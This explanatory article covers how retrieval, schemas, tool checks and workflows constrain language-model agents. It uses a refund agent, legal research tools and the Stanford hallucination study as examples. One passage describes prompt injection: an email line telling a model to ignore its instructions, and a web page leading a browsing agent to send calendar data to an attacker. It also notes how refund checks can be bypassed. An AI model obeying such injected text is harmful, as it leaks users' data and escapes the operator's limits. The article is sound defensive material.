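# How retrieval, tool protocols, workflows and specifications limit the risks of language-model agents

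## What a language-model agent is and where it can be constrained

A language-model agent is a computer program in which a language model repeatedly takes in text, proposes an action and receives the result. The language model is a large statistical model that continues the text it receives, so by itself it can only produce more text. The program around it turns some of that text into actions, such as searching a database, editing a file or paying a refund. Companies use agents to answer customers and to write software, as with OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

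A conventional refund program follows rules that a programmer wrote, and it handles the same order the same way every time. The language model inside an agent, its *probabilistic core*, produces each output from learned probabilities, so nobody can list in advance everything it might propose. Engineers therefore limit what the model receives and what its proposals can cause. The effectiveness of each limit depends on where it is placed in the program.

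### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, and other agents work in much the same way. The program first assembles a *context* from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the user's latest request. It converts this text into *tokens*, whole numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of one. The model then computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next.

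Suppose the text so far ends with "Your refund comes to $". The model might give the token "40" a probability of 0.93 and "45" a probability of 0.04, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next. It could always pick the most probable token, but applications seldom do, according to *The Price of Intelligence* (Russinovich, Salem and colleagues). They *sample*, drawing at random according to the probabilities, so "45" turns up about one time in 25. Developers can lower the "temperature" to favour likely tokens more strongly, or use top-k and top-p to exclude unlikely ones, but none of these settings checks the refund amount against the order record.

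The model generates its output token by token, producing either a reply to the user or a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named function with stated arguments. The surrounding program runs the function, appends the result to the context and runs the model again, repeating this cycle until the model replies to the user. Bolin writes that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The results accumulate in the context, so an early mistake usually stays there and later outputs build on it.

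### Two boundaries

An engineer can intervene in this loop at two points. At the *input boundary*, instructions, documents and tool results enter the model's context. At the *behaviour boundary*, the surrounding program allows or refuses the model's proposed actions before they take effect. The second boundary exists because the model can affect the outside world only through the program that runs its tool calls. Amazon Web Services' *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* concludes that designers should treat the model as an untrusted actor and check each tool call at the behaviour boundary.

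A *soft constraint* is a limit stated in the context, which the model may break. A *hard constraint* is a limit that ordinary code enforces whatever the model outputs. Developers train models to give some parts of the context more weight than others. Codex, for example, labels every item with a role, and the developer's instructions rank above the user's. But the software joins all the items into one sequence of tokens before the model processes them, and nothing in the model's architecture prevents it from following a lower-ranking instruction over a higher-ranking one. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls role boundaries "a learned convention rather than a hard security guarantee".

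Attackers exploit this through *prompt injection*, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. In an example from Russinovich and colleagues, a user asks a model to summarise an email, and one line of the email tells the model to ignore its instructions and reply "I have been hacked!" Some models comply. Prompt injection can do much more damage when the model has tools. Li and colleagues describe a web page whose text could make a browsing agent read a user's calendar and send the entries to an attacker's server.

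A filter at the input boundary is one kind of *guardrail*, a check around a model that can block or change its inputs, outputs or actions. Filters catch some injections, but Li and colleagues warn about false alarms. If 100 documents in a million are malicious and the filter wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, an agent that discards every flagged document loses about 10,000 harmless documents while removing at most 100 malicious ones.

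The main engineering methods constrain an agent at different points. Retrieval searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the context at the input boundary, to base the model's output on evidence. Output formats restrict the shape of what the model writes, often with a *schema*, a machine-readable description of the fields and types the data must have. Tool protocols standardise how an agent discovers tools, calls them and receives their results, so they apply at both the input and output boundaries. Workflows fix the sequence of steps in code and leave some of them to the model. Specifications state what the system must or must not do. They are soft constraints when an engineer pastes them into the context and hard constraints when code checks each action against them.

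### A refund agent with a $50 limit

For example, a shop might let its agent refund up to $50 without approval. A customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived broken. The model requests the order record, the program fetches it, and the model proposes a refund with an order number and an amount.

The shop can write the $50 refund limit into the agent's instructions. The model will probably follow it in most conversations, but a customer who insists that a manager has already agreed to $500 may get it to break the rule. The shop can instead put a few lines of code in front of the payment system to block any refund above $50 unless a manager's approval is on file. If the check is correct and nothing can bypass it, an unapproved $500 refund is impossible, whatever the model outputs. Companies can also buy a checking layer that runs outside the agent's code, such as the one described in AWS's *Policy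 in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

Both conditions take care to meet. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a sample rule in Cedar, the language AWS customers use to write such checks. The requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the code tests whether the amount is below 500, so the rule refuses a refund of exactly $500. That error only inconveniences a customer. A more serious one would occur if a check with a $50 limit expected cents and received dollars. It would compare 500 with 5,000 and allow a $500 refund.

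An approval must also come from a record that the model cannot alter. If the model fills in an "approved" field in the tool call, it can write "true", and the hard constraint becomes a soft one. AWS distinguishes facts in the user's login token, which the model cannot alter, from arguments that the model writes.

Bypasses are easy to overlook. AWS's check covers only the tool traffic that passes through its gateway. The Codex sandbox applies only to the built-in tool for running commands, so tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. If a shop checks its refund tool but forgets a second tool for issuing store credit, an agent can still give away the same money as credit. An agent can also pay out $500 in ten separate refunds of $50, each of which passes the check. To prevent this, the shop needs a cap on the total or a rate limit like the one Li and colleagues recommend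 for financial transactions.

Now suppose the model mixes up two order numbers and proposes a $40 refund to the wrong customer. The amount is under $50, so the check passes it and the money goes out. The shop could add a rule that the order must belong to the logged-in customer, which would stop this error if the login and the order records are right. The agent could still pay the right customer $40 for a kettle that was never broken, because no database field records the kettle's condition on arrival. Code can enforce a rule only on facts it can look up, and the shop has left the model to judge the customer's story.

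*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after the constraints are applied. If this agent pays 10,000 refunds a month and one in a hundred goes to the wrong person, the shop loses at most 100 times $50, or $5,000, a month. The $50 limit caps the size of each mistake but doesn't reduce how often the model makes one.

### Same output, right form, correct output

Calling an agent "deterministic" or "reliable" can mean three different things: it gives the same output every time, its output has the right form, or its output is correct. An agent can have any one of these properties without the others.

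Repeatability depends mostly on how the program samples tokens. If it always takes the most probable token, the same context should lead to the same output. But if the most probable order number is wrong, the agent then makes the same wrong refund on every run. Russinovich and colleagues note that a model might recall a fact in 99% of random draws and miss it in 1%, or, without randomness, recall it for 99% of phrasings of the question and miss it for the other 1%. Removing the randomness doesn't help a customer whose wording falls in that last 1%. Variation is not always a fault, since two differently worded replies can both be right.

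The form of a tool call is easier to guarantee than its correctness. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Tool Use*, Minneker (2026) sets students an exercise about a restaurant-booking tool that receives an empty name, a party of minus three and the date "yesterday". A schema that requires a non-empty name, a positive number and a calendar date rejects all of these. But it accepts a table for four on Friday when the customer wanted Saturday. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) write in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that "a valid tool call can be the wrong action". To establish that a booking is correct, someone has to compare it with what the customer wanted, and often the only record of that is the conversation the model misread.

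### Errors over many steps

Small error rates grow over a long task. If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and the task succeeds only when every step does, then the probabilities multiply:

P(success) = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

| Chance that each step succeeds | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 82% | 37% |
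| 0.999 | 99% | 98% | 90% |

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of a flawless run drops below one half at step 69. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) extends the calculation to 1,000 steps, where 0.004% of runs would succeed. These figures appear often in arguments against long-running agents. As *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) makes explicit, they assume that errors are independent and that the final answer is right only if every step is. In practice, errors are often correlated and often do not make the final answer wrong.

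The steps are not independent, because one error tends to lead to others. Wang and colleagues cite SWE-agent, an early coding agent, whose edits with GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of that gap. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports an experiment that avoids this problem by giving models the same task at two lengths. In four trials with two openly available models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. So *p* can depend on *n*, and a success rate measured on short tasks may overestimate success on long ones.

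Researchers have not settled whether the failure rate rises or falls as an agent works through a task. Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a roughly constant rate could explain the available data. He has since withdrawn the idea and argues in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the rate falls. Zhao objects that a curve of success against task length cannot show this, because it mixes easy tasks with hard ones. If half of all tasks fail at 10% per step and the other half at 0.1%, the average failure rate is about 5% at the first step. By the twenty-first step it is about 1%, because most of the hard tasks have already failed, even though the rate within each task is constant.

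Whether an error is fatal depends on the task and on the chance of repair. In the 10,664 runs behind *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), success fell most steeply with length on tasks where one wrong early edit spoils everything after it. Wang and colleagues illustrate the value of repair with a small model. Each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and a run that contains an error has a 5% chance per step of failing for good. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps without repair, compared with about 60% if the agent has a 25% chance per step of correcting an error. These parameters are invented, but they show how inaccurate the plain formula can be, since it gives a success rate of 5% in both cases.

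Agents do not reliably make such repairs unaided. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample excludes successful runs, so it would miss any complete recoveries, and no human has yet checked the annotations. Designers can also build the correction into the surrounding program. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* by splitting a task into very small steps and putting each one to a vote.

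## Retrieval: legal research tools that answer from case law

The refund agent could fetch the right record by its order number. But when a lawyer asks whether an employer must accommodate a disabled employee's commute, there is no number to look up, so a program has to search a huge collection of court opinions and statutes for text that resembles the question.

A language model can also answer without documents, from patterns it learned in training. When it does, it often *hallucinates*, producing a plausible statement that is false or that its evidence does not support. A New York lawyer, for example, faced sanctions for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) cites earlier research in which general-purpose chatbots hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries. To reduce such errors, legal publishers turned to a form of retrieval called *retrieval-augmented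 generation* (RAG).

### From a question to a cited answer

Before any question arrives, the program splits each document into *chunks*, because whole opinions are too long to compare and only a few would fit in the model's prompt. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (Elchafei, Swain and colleagues, 2026) used chunks of 300 tokens, with an overlap of 50 between neighbours. With those settings, a court opinion of 13,000 tokens becomes about 52 chunks. A split can separate a rule from its exception, or a defendant's argument from the page where the court rejects it.

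Next the program indexes the chunks. An *embedding model*, a neural network trained for the purpose, converts each chunk into a *vector*, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When a question arrives, the same model converts it too, and the program searches for the closest chunks. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

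similarity(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| × |c|)

Here q is the question's vector and c is the chunk's, and a value of 1 means they point the same way. The value reflects wording and topic, but not whether the court that wrote the passage has authority in the lawyer's state or whether a higher court has since overruled the decision. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason RAG is harder in law than in many other fields.

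The program then ranks the results and keeps the best few. Elchafei and colleagues kept five, since fewer might miss the evidence and more would add irrelevant or conflicting text. Their models therefore received about 1,500 tokens of evidence per query, and any decisive passage ranked sixth or lower was left out.

The program inserts the chosen chunks into the context with the question, usually with an instruction to rely on them. That instruction is a soft constraint, and the model can still misread a passage, blend it with something from training, or ignore it. A passage that an attacker wrote can also contain a prompt injection.

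Citations are a separate source of error. The model may write them as it writes the answer, or the program may attach them to finished sentences afterwards. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool attached them afterwards and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as no longer good law. They repeatedly saw the tool state a proposition from an overruled case without citing the case, so readers had no source to check for the claims most likely to be false.

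### A real citation and a supporting one

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States, and both marketed RAG tools as a way to prevent hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters wrote that it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content in Westlaw. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, said its assistant CoCounsel did not make up facts.

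Whether such claims are true depends on what counts as a hallucination. If the word means a citation to a case that doesn't exist, ordinary code can prevent it by looking up every citation in the publisher's database and not linking any that are missing. That would be a useful hard constraint, but it wouldn't check whether the case supports the sentence that cites it.

Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale therefore graded answers on correctness and groundedness. An answer is *correct* if it is factually right and relevant to the question. A correct answer is *grounded* if its key statements cite legal documents that support them, and *misgrounded* if it cites a document that does not support the statement. They count incorrect or misgrounded answers as hallucinations, and refusals or correct answers without citations as incomplete.

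One of their examples is the statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. *Obergefell v. Hodges* supports it, because the Supreme Court recognised the right in that case. *Miranda v. Arizona* is also a real case, but it concerns police questioning, so an answer citing it would be misgrounded even though the statement is true and the link works. The researchers point out that, under the narrow definition, a provider could link every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education* and still call its tool's citations hallucination-free.

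Their standard is also stricter than the usual one in computer science, which counts an answer as grounded if it follows the documents supplied, whether or not they are relevant. If a tool receives a Texas case for a question about Ohio law and summarises it faithfully, the answer meets the usual standard, but a lawyer who relied on it could lose a case.

### 202 questions

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not later pick questions to suit a conclusion. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice materials. Another 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. The team ran the questions on Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI in March and April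 2024, and on Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research that May. They graded the responses by hand. Another grader regraded 48 of the responses without having seen the original grades and agreed on 85.4% of them.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | over 17% |

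Ask Practical Law AI searched only practice guides written by the company's own lawyers and had no direct access to cases or statutes, which explains why so many of its responses were incomplete. Its hallucination rate looks as low as that of Lexis+ AI only because it gave so few complete answers. Among complete answers, about a fifth of those from Lexis+ AI were hallucinations, compared with 44% for Westlaw and nearly half for Ask Practical Law AI.

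Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. A single false statement makes the whole answer count as a hallucination, so longer answers have more chances to fail, just as longer tasks do.

The team also put the same questions to GPT-4 without any documents, and it hallucinated more often than any of the three legal tools. But when the tools did answer directly, the answers from Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's direct answers. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the products differ from plain GPT-4 in other, unpublished ways. The researchers had also told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have made it less likely to decline to answer.

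The tools did best on questions with a false premise. One question was based on an outdated time limit for a type of lawsuit, and Lexis+ AI pointed out the mistake and cited the amended statute.

### The notable opinions of Judge Wilgarten

Another exchange in the paper shows how errors at different steps combine. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten. No judge by that name has ever existed, and the tool should have said so. Instead, it returned *Luther v. Locke*, a 2010 decision from a federal court in Virginia.

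The case is real, and the first error was in the search. The researchers think the case ranked highly because the plaintiff was named William Luther and the order, only about 900 words long, contains the word "judge" nine times. A search that returns the closest matches will return something even when the collection contains no answer.

The model then compounded the problem by presenting the order as Wilgarten's work and implying, in its description, that a Judge Ellis had written it. The author was a Judge Brinkema, who was dealing with an appeal from an earlier decision by Ellis. The order was not notable either, since it was unpublished and only one case outside its own history had cited it. Looking up the author's name would have exposed the main error, but the program would first have had to detect that the question required a lookup.

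Magesh and colleagues sorted the hallucinations by likely cause, allowing more than one cause for each:

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Poor retrieval means the search missed the best sources. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", for example, Lexis+ AI relied on a source defining "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. An authority is inapplicable if it comes from the wrong court, concerns the wrong statute, or has been overruled. In a reasoning error, the model draws the wrong conclusion from useful text. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the claim that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the loan money,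 but the Supreme Court held the opposite in that case.

The researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved, but not the exact excerpts that reached the model, so these causes are informed guesses. If these guesses are roughly right, a better search engine would help Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw's tool, which often retrieved relevant material but misused it.

### The vendors' replies

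The first version of the study, in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. A company spokesperson then said in Law360's article *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching primary law and that AI-Assisted Research was the right tool for that. Thomson Reuters later gave the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research, and they found that it hallucinated on a third of the questions.

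In Thomson Reuters's reply to the new results, Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, wrote that the tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests on the kinds of questions customers ask. Two lawyers graded each answer in those tests, and a third settled disagreements. He suggested that the study had included types of question that the company rarely or never sees. Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, also proposed the term "errors" instead of "hallucinations", because people often use "hallucination" only for fabrications.

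LexisNexis's chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, said in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) that the researchers had not contacted the company and that its own data suggested a much lower rate. The company said in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that it had never promised perfection, only that its linked citations were free of hallucinations. It added that a second-generation release addressed many of the problems.

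Dahn's objection about the questions is fair. The researchers deliberately chose hard questions and say that their rates are not estimates for everyday use. A tool could be 90% accurate on customers' questions and 42% accurate on the researchers' questions, particularly as the researchers did not count incomplete answers as accurate. But neither company backed its reply with data that outsiders could check, and even by Thomson Reuters's own figure, about one answer in ten is inaccurate.

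### Newer tools, and a brief with three false quotations

These results describe products from the spring of 2024. LexisNexis released its Protégé assistant in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released a new CoCounsel that August, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* calls the Stanford study outdated and says current tools are much better, but gives no error rates for them. It also traces how the vendors toned down their advertising. LexisNexis, for instance, retitled a post to promise "Trustworthy" citations instead of "Hallucination-Free" ones.

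The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has since dealt with a brief that a lawyer prepared with CoCounsel. The defendant in *United States v. Farris* (2026) was appealing a sentencing enhancement for his leading role in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload documents from the lower court to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft. Howe worked on the draft for six hours and filed it. The judges became suspicious when they saw that the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

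Every authority that the judges questioned in the brief was real, but three quotations did not appear in the sources cited for them, and the judges could not find similar wording elsewhere. The brief also said that in *United States v. Washington* the court had reversed an enhancement like Farris's, but the court had upheld it. A second case, *United States v. Anthony*, was decided on a counting question irrelevant to Farris, and the defendant in that case had conceded that he supervised others. Howe admitted that the AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not checked the draft properly.

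The Sixth Circuit refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. This single case shows that a newer product could still make such errors, but not how often CoCounsel makes them.

An ordinary program that searched each cited source for the words in quotation marks would have flagged all three quotations. It would have missed the brief's misstatement of how *Washington* was decided, because that claim was not a quotation.

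### Legal agents that search for themselves

The tools in the Stanford study looked like chatbots to their users. Newer systems plan their research and decide which searches to run. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 such agents on questions of Chinese law. Most could search statutes and past cases, look up the exact text of an article, and search the web as a fallback. The best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, still hallucinated at least once in 89.0% of its runs.

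That figure is not comparable with the 17% to 33% above. Zhou and colleagues examined the whole record of each run for 27 kinds of error, including skipped steps and badly chosen tools. They also selected hard questions, keeping a closed-ended one only if six other models had each failed it on four attempts. A language model graded the runs, and its decisions matched those of human experts 86.9% of the time. With so many kinds of error to check for, even occasional false alarms could raise the share of runs recorded as having at least one error.

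In their results on closed-ended questions, an average of 68% of the correct answers came with at least one substantive legal error in the reasoning. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses. A lawyer who checked only the final answer would have missed the errors and might have copied the faulty reasoning into a brief.

The benchmark distinguishes an invented source from a real one that the agent misapplies, such as an article on joint marital property cited as a rule on joint debts. It also has a category for misreading what a tool returns. An agent might receive five relevant statutes and read only the first, or mistake a 2018 case for one from 2008.

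One of the agent designs, LawThinker, has a separate phase for verifying citations and checking whether a law fits the facts. With GPT-5.4 as the model, it made process errors in 46% of runs, compared with 60% for the simple loop. Errors about the law itself hardly changed, at 90.0% and 90.3%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the verification phase did not reduce even process errors, and with the smaller models they became more common. Both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro now have successors, which may do better.

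### Relevant passages and sufficient ones

A passage can be relevant to a question without containing enough to answer it. If a user asks about a filing deadline and the tool retrieves five passages about filing deadlines, but none gives the current number of days, the model has to decline to answer or supply the number itself.

Elchafei and colleagues studied what models do with retrieved passages. They split 1,500 medical questions into 11,007 smaller ones, called facets, and tested three small or older models on each facet in three modes. In the strict mode, the model had to answer from the retrieved passages alone or return a fixed "no answer" reply. In the soft mode, it could add its own knowledge, and in the last mode it received no passages.

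Retrieval clearly helped in 38.1% of facets, where the model failed without documents and succeeded in the strict mode. The researchers judged that the search had found nothing relevant in only 7.0%. They classed 28.4% as "overridden", meaning that the search found relevant evidence but the model relied on what it had learned in training. The overridden share was 42.3% on a second set of questions, drawn from Wikipedia. They conclude that hallucinations in RAG come less from poor searching than from poor use of what the search finds.

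The percentages make the evidence for that conclusion look stronger than it is. A facet counted as overridden when the strict mode failed and another mode succeeded. The same pattern would appear if the passages were on topic but lacked the answer, and the model rightly declined. The three models also used the same retriever, yet the share of facets with no relevant evidence was 0.1% for Llama 3 8B and 20.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the categories must depend partly on how each model responds. The study shows that relevant passages often accompany an answer that does not follow from them, but not how often the passages were sufficient.

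Retrieved passages can lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. One Wikipedia question asked for the national descent of an Ottoman grand vizier. GPT-4o mini correctly identified him as a Serb without documents, declined to answer in the strict mode and said "Bosnian" in the soft mode.

One remedy is to instruct the tool to decline when its passages are insufficient, as Casetext said CoCounsel would, though the model may not follow the instruction and has to judge for itself what is sufficient. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "Bosnian" in all three modes, including the strict one.

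Declining to answer also has a drawback. Gemini's answers to medical fact questions scored 0.376 for word overlap with the reference answers in the soft mode and 0.222 in the strict mode, on a scale from 0 to 1. A refusal scores as low as a completely wrong answer, so these scores don't show whether the refusals were justified. A buyer would need to know how often a tool refuses when it has enough evidence and how often it answers when it does not. Both matter for Ask Practical Law AI, which gave incomplete responses to most questions and still hallucinated in nearly half of the rest.

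### What can be checked

The operator of a RAG program can log exactly which passages entered the model's context. Users may know less, since the legal tools of 2024 listed the documents they retrieved but not the excerpts given to the model. Code can also check that each cited case exists, that each quotation appears in the cited case, and that the publisher's database does not list the case as overruled. Errors or gaps in the database can make these checks unreliable.

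They would still have passed one of the answers from Lexis+ AI. Asked about abortion law, the tool applied the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which described the old standard and which no court had overturned. To find the error, a lawyer had to read *Reynolds* and know that *Casey* had been overruled.

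Reading every source takes much of the time that the tool was supposed to save. Stanford HAI reports that the law firm Paul Weiss tested one AI product for nearly a year and a half without producing hard metrics, because the work of checking its output made any gain in efficiency hard to measure. Magesh and colleagues consider these tools most useful at the start of research, for suggesting cases for the lawyer to read.

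## Output formats: forcing a model to write valid JSON

A payment program needs the order number and the amount exactly where it expects them, so agents usually write tool calls in JSON, a text format for data with named fields, such as `{"order": 48213, "amount": 40}`. Developers can paste a JSON schema into the prompt, check each output against it and ask the model to try again after a failure. Retries take time and money and may never succeed, according to JSON Schema's *dottxt case study*.

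*Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the older model gpt-4-0613 complied with complex schemas less than 40% of the time on OpenAI's own benchmark. OpenAI trained a new version of GPT-4o to follow schemas, which raised the rate to 93%. At that rate, if failures are independent, an agent that makes 20 such calls would match the schema on every call in only 23% of runs. OpenAI then restricted the tokens the model could produce, and compliance reached 100%.

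### From a schema to a list of allowed tokens

The technique is called *constrained decoding*. It applies at the moment when the program picks the next token, and it works as follows:

1. Before the model writes anything, an engine compiles the schema into an *automaton*, a set of states with rules for what may come next in each.
2. At each step the model computes its token probabilities as usual, and the engine finds the tokens that leave at least one valid way to finish.
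3. The engine sets the probability of every other token to zero. This is called *masking*. It then *renormalises*, dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1.
4. The program picks a token, the automaton moves to its next state, and the cycle repeats until the output is complete.

The new probability of an allowed token t is p(t) / Z, where p(t) is the model's original probability for t and Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens.

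Engines differ in the kind of automaton they build. Outlines, an open-source engine, compiles a schema into a finite state machine, according to *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026). OpenAI uses a context-free grammar, which can also describe data nested to any depth, such as a menu that contains menus. Either kind of engine must handle tokens that don't line up with the grammar's symbols. For example, one token may contain a closing quotation mark, a comma and the start of the next field. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) calls this mismatch the main source of complexity in such engines.

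Suppose the shop's refund tool requires a five-digit order number and a whole number of dollars from 1 to 50. The customer's kettle cost $40, but he insists that a manager promised him $500, and the model is inclined to agree. For simplicity, let each digit be one token. While the model writes the order number, the engine allows only digits, and after the fifth digit only a comma. The amount then proceeds like this, with invented probabilities:

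| Amount so far | Model's probabilities | Allowed tokens | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | "5" 0.90, "4" 0.10 | 1 to 9 | "5" 0.90, "4" 0.10 |
| 5 | "0" 1.00 | "0" or closing brace | "0" 1.00 |
| 50 | "0" 0.98, closing brace 0.02 | closing brace | closing brace 1.00 |

If the first digit is 4, the model completes the amount as 40 and the mask has no effect. The mask makes a request for $500 impossible, but in 90% of runs the model writes a request for $50, which is $10 too much. That request passes the shop's payment check, whereas a request for $500 would have failed it and might have alerted someone that the conversation had gone wrong.

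### How masking shifts the probabilities

Without the mask, this model would write 500 in 88.2% of runs, 50 in 1.8% and 40 in 10%. If the program discarded every 500 and drew again, 40 would make up 85% of the accepted outputs and 50 the other 15%. This is the model's distribution restricted to valid outputs, which *AdapTrack* (2025) defines as the one where any two valid outputs keep the ratio of probabilities that the model gave them. Masking instead produces 50 in 90% of runs and 40 in 10%, because the program has already committed to the digit 5 when the mask blocks the likely continuation.

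The probability of a complete output under masking is

P(output) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

where each Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens at one step on the way to that output. For 50 this gives 0.018 / 0.02 = 0.90, and for 40 it gives 0.10 / 1 = 0.10. The outputs that gain most are those where the model was about to write something invalid.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model writes strings of five binary digits, with all 32 strings equally likely. The grammar accepts any string that starts with 1, but only 00000 among those that start with 0. Each of the 17 valid strings should have a probability of 1/17, or about 6%. Under masking, the model starts with 0 half the time and must then write 00000, so that string has a probability of 1/2.

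The effect depends on details that a developer may never see, such as which numbers have their own token. If the refund model's vocabulary had single tokens for "500", "50" and "40", the mask would remove "500" at the first step and the model would write 40 in 85% of runs.

An exact correction requires the total probability of all valid endings that could follow each candidate token, which *GrammarRL* (2026) describes as generally impractical to compute. Discarding invalid outputs and redrawing gives the right distribution, but the refund example would take 8.5 draws on average. In tests by Özgü and colleagues, a more refined sampling method ran up to 20 times slower than masking. Their own method trains a small model to estimate the correction from the state of the automaton. It took at most 1.25 times as long as masking and brought the distribution four to five times closer to the target,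 by a standard measure of how much distributions differ.

Masking does not make a correct answer less likely if the schema permits that answer and the prompt and the model's prior reasoning stay the same. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Constrained Decoding*. The proof follows from the formula above, since dividing a probability by numbers no greater than 1 cannot make it smaller. In the refund example, the right amount has a 10% chance both before and after masking, but the other 90% changes from mostly invalid requests to valid requests for the wrong amount.

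### What the guarantee covers

Constrained decoding guarantees that every completed output fits the part of the schema that the engine supports and correctly enforces, but the model may not complete its output. Generation stops at a token limit set by the developer or the provider, and a JSON object cut off partway is invalid. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 for detailed JSON solutions to competition maths problems. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49% of the responses reached the limit. With 8,192 tokens, 2% did. Fan did not use constrained decoding, but it would not have changed the token limit.

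OpenAI also lets the model refuse an unsafe request, in which case the reply contains a refusal message instead of the requested data. At launch, the guarantee did not cover parallel tool calls either. The program receiving the output has to handle each of these cases.

Unsupported schema features are harder to notice. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, collected 9,558 real schemas from sources such as public code repositories and server configuration files. They recorded how many schemas each engine accepted, and for how many it then produced a compliant output within the time allowed. The table gives results for schemas that describe function calls and for a hard set from GitHub with 100 to 500 fields each:

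| Engine | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: compliant | Hard set: accepted | Hard set: compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |

The open engines ran with a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, so their rates are not directly comparable with OpenAI's. The benchmark also comes from the Guidance project's own repository, so Guidance's lead warrants some caution. Many of Outlines' failures were timeouts, because it could take between 40 seconds and 10 minutes to process features such as limits on the length of a list.

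OpenAI rejected 91% of the hard schemas, but every output for the rest complied. XGrammar accepted far more schemas but often failed to enforce them. On an official test suite that covers 45 categories of schema features, XGrammar let through invalid data in 38 categories and Guidance in one. When an engine rejects a schema, the developer gets an error message and can simplify it. But if the engine accepts the schema and ignores a limit of 50, the developer may not find out until the model outputs 500. Checking the finished output with an ordinary validator catches this and takes little compute.

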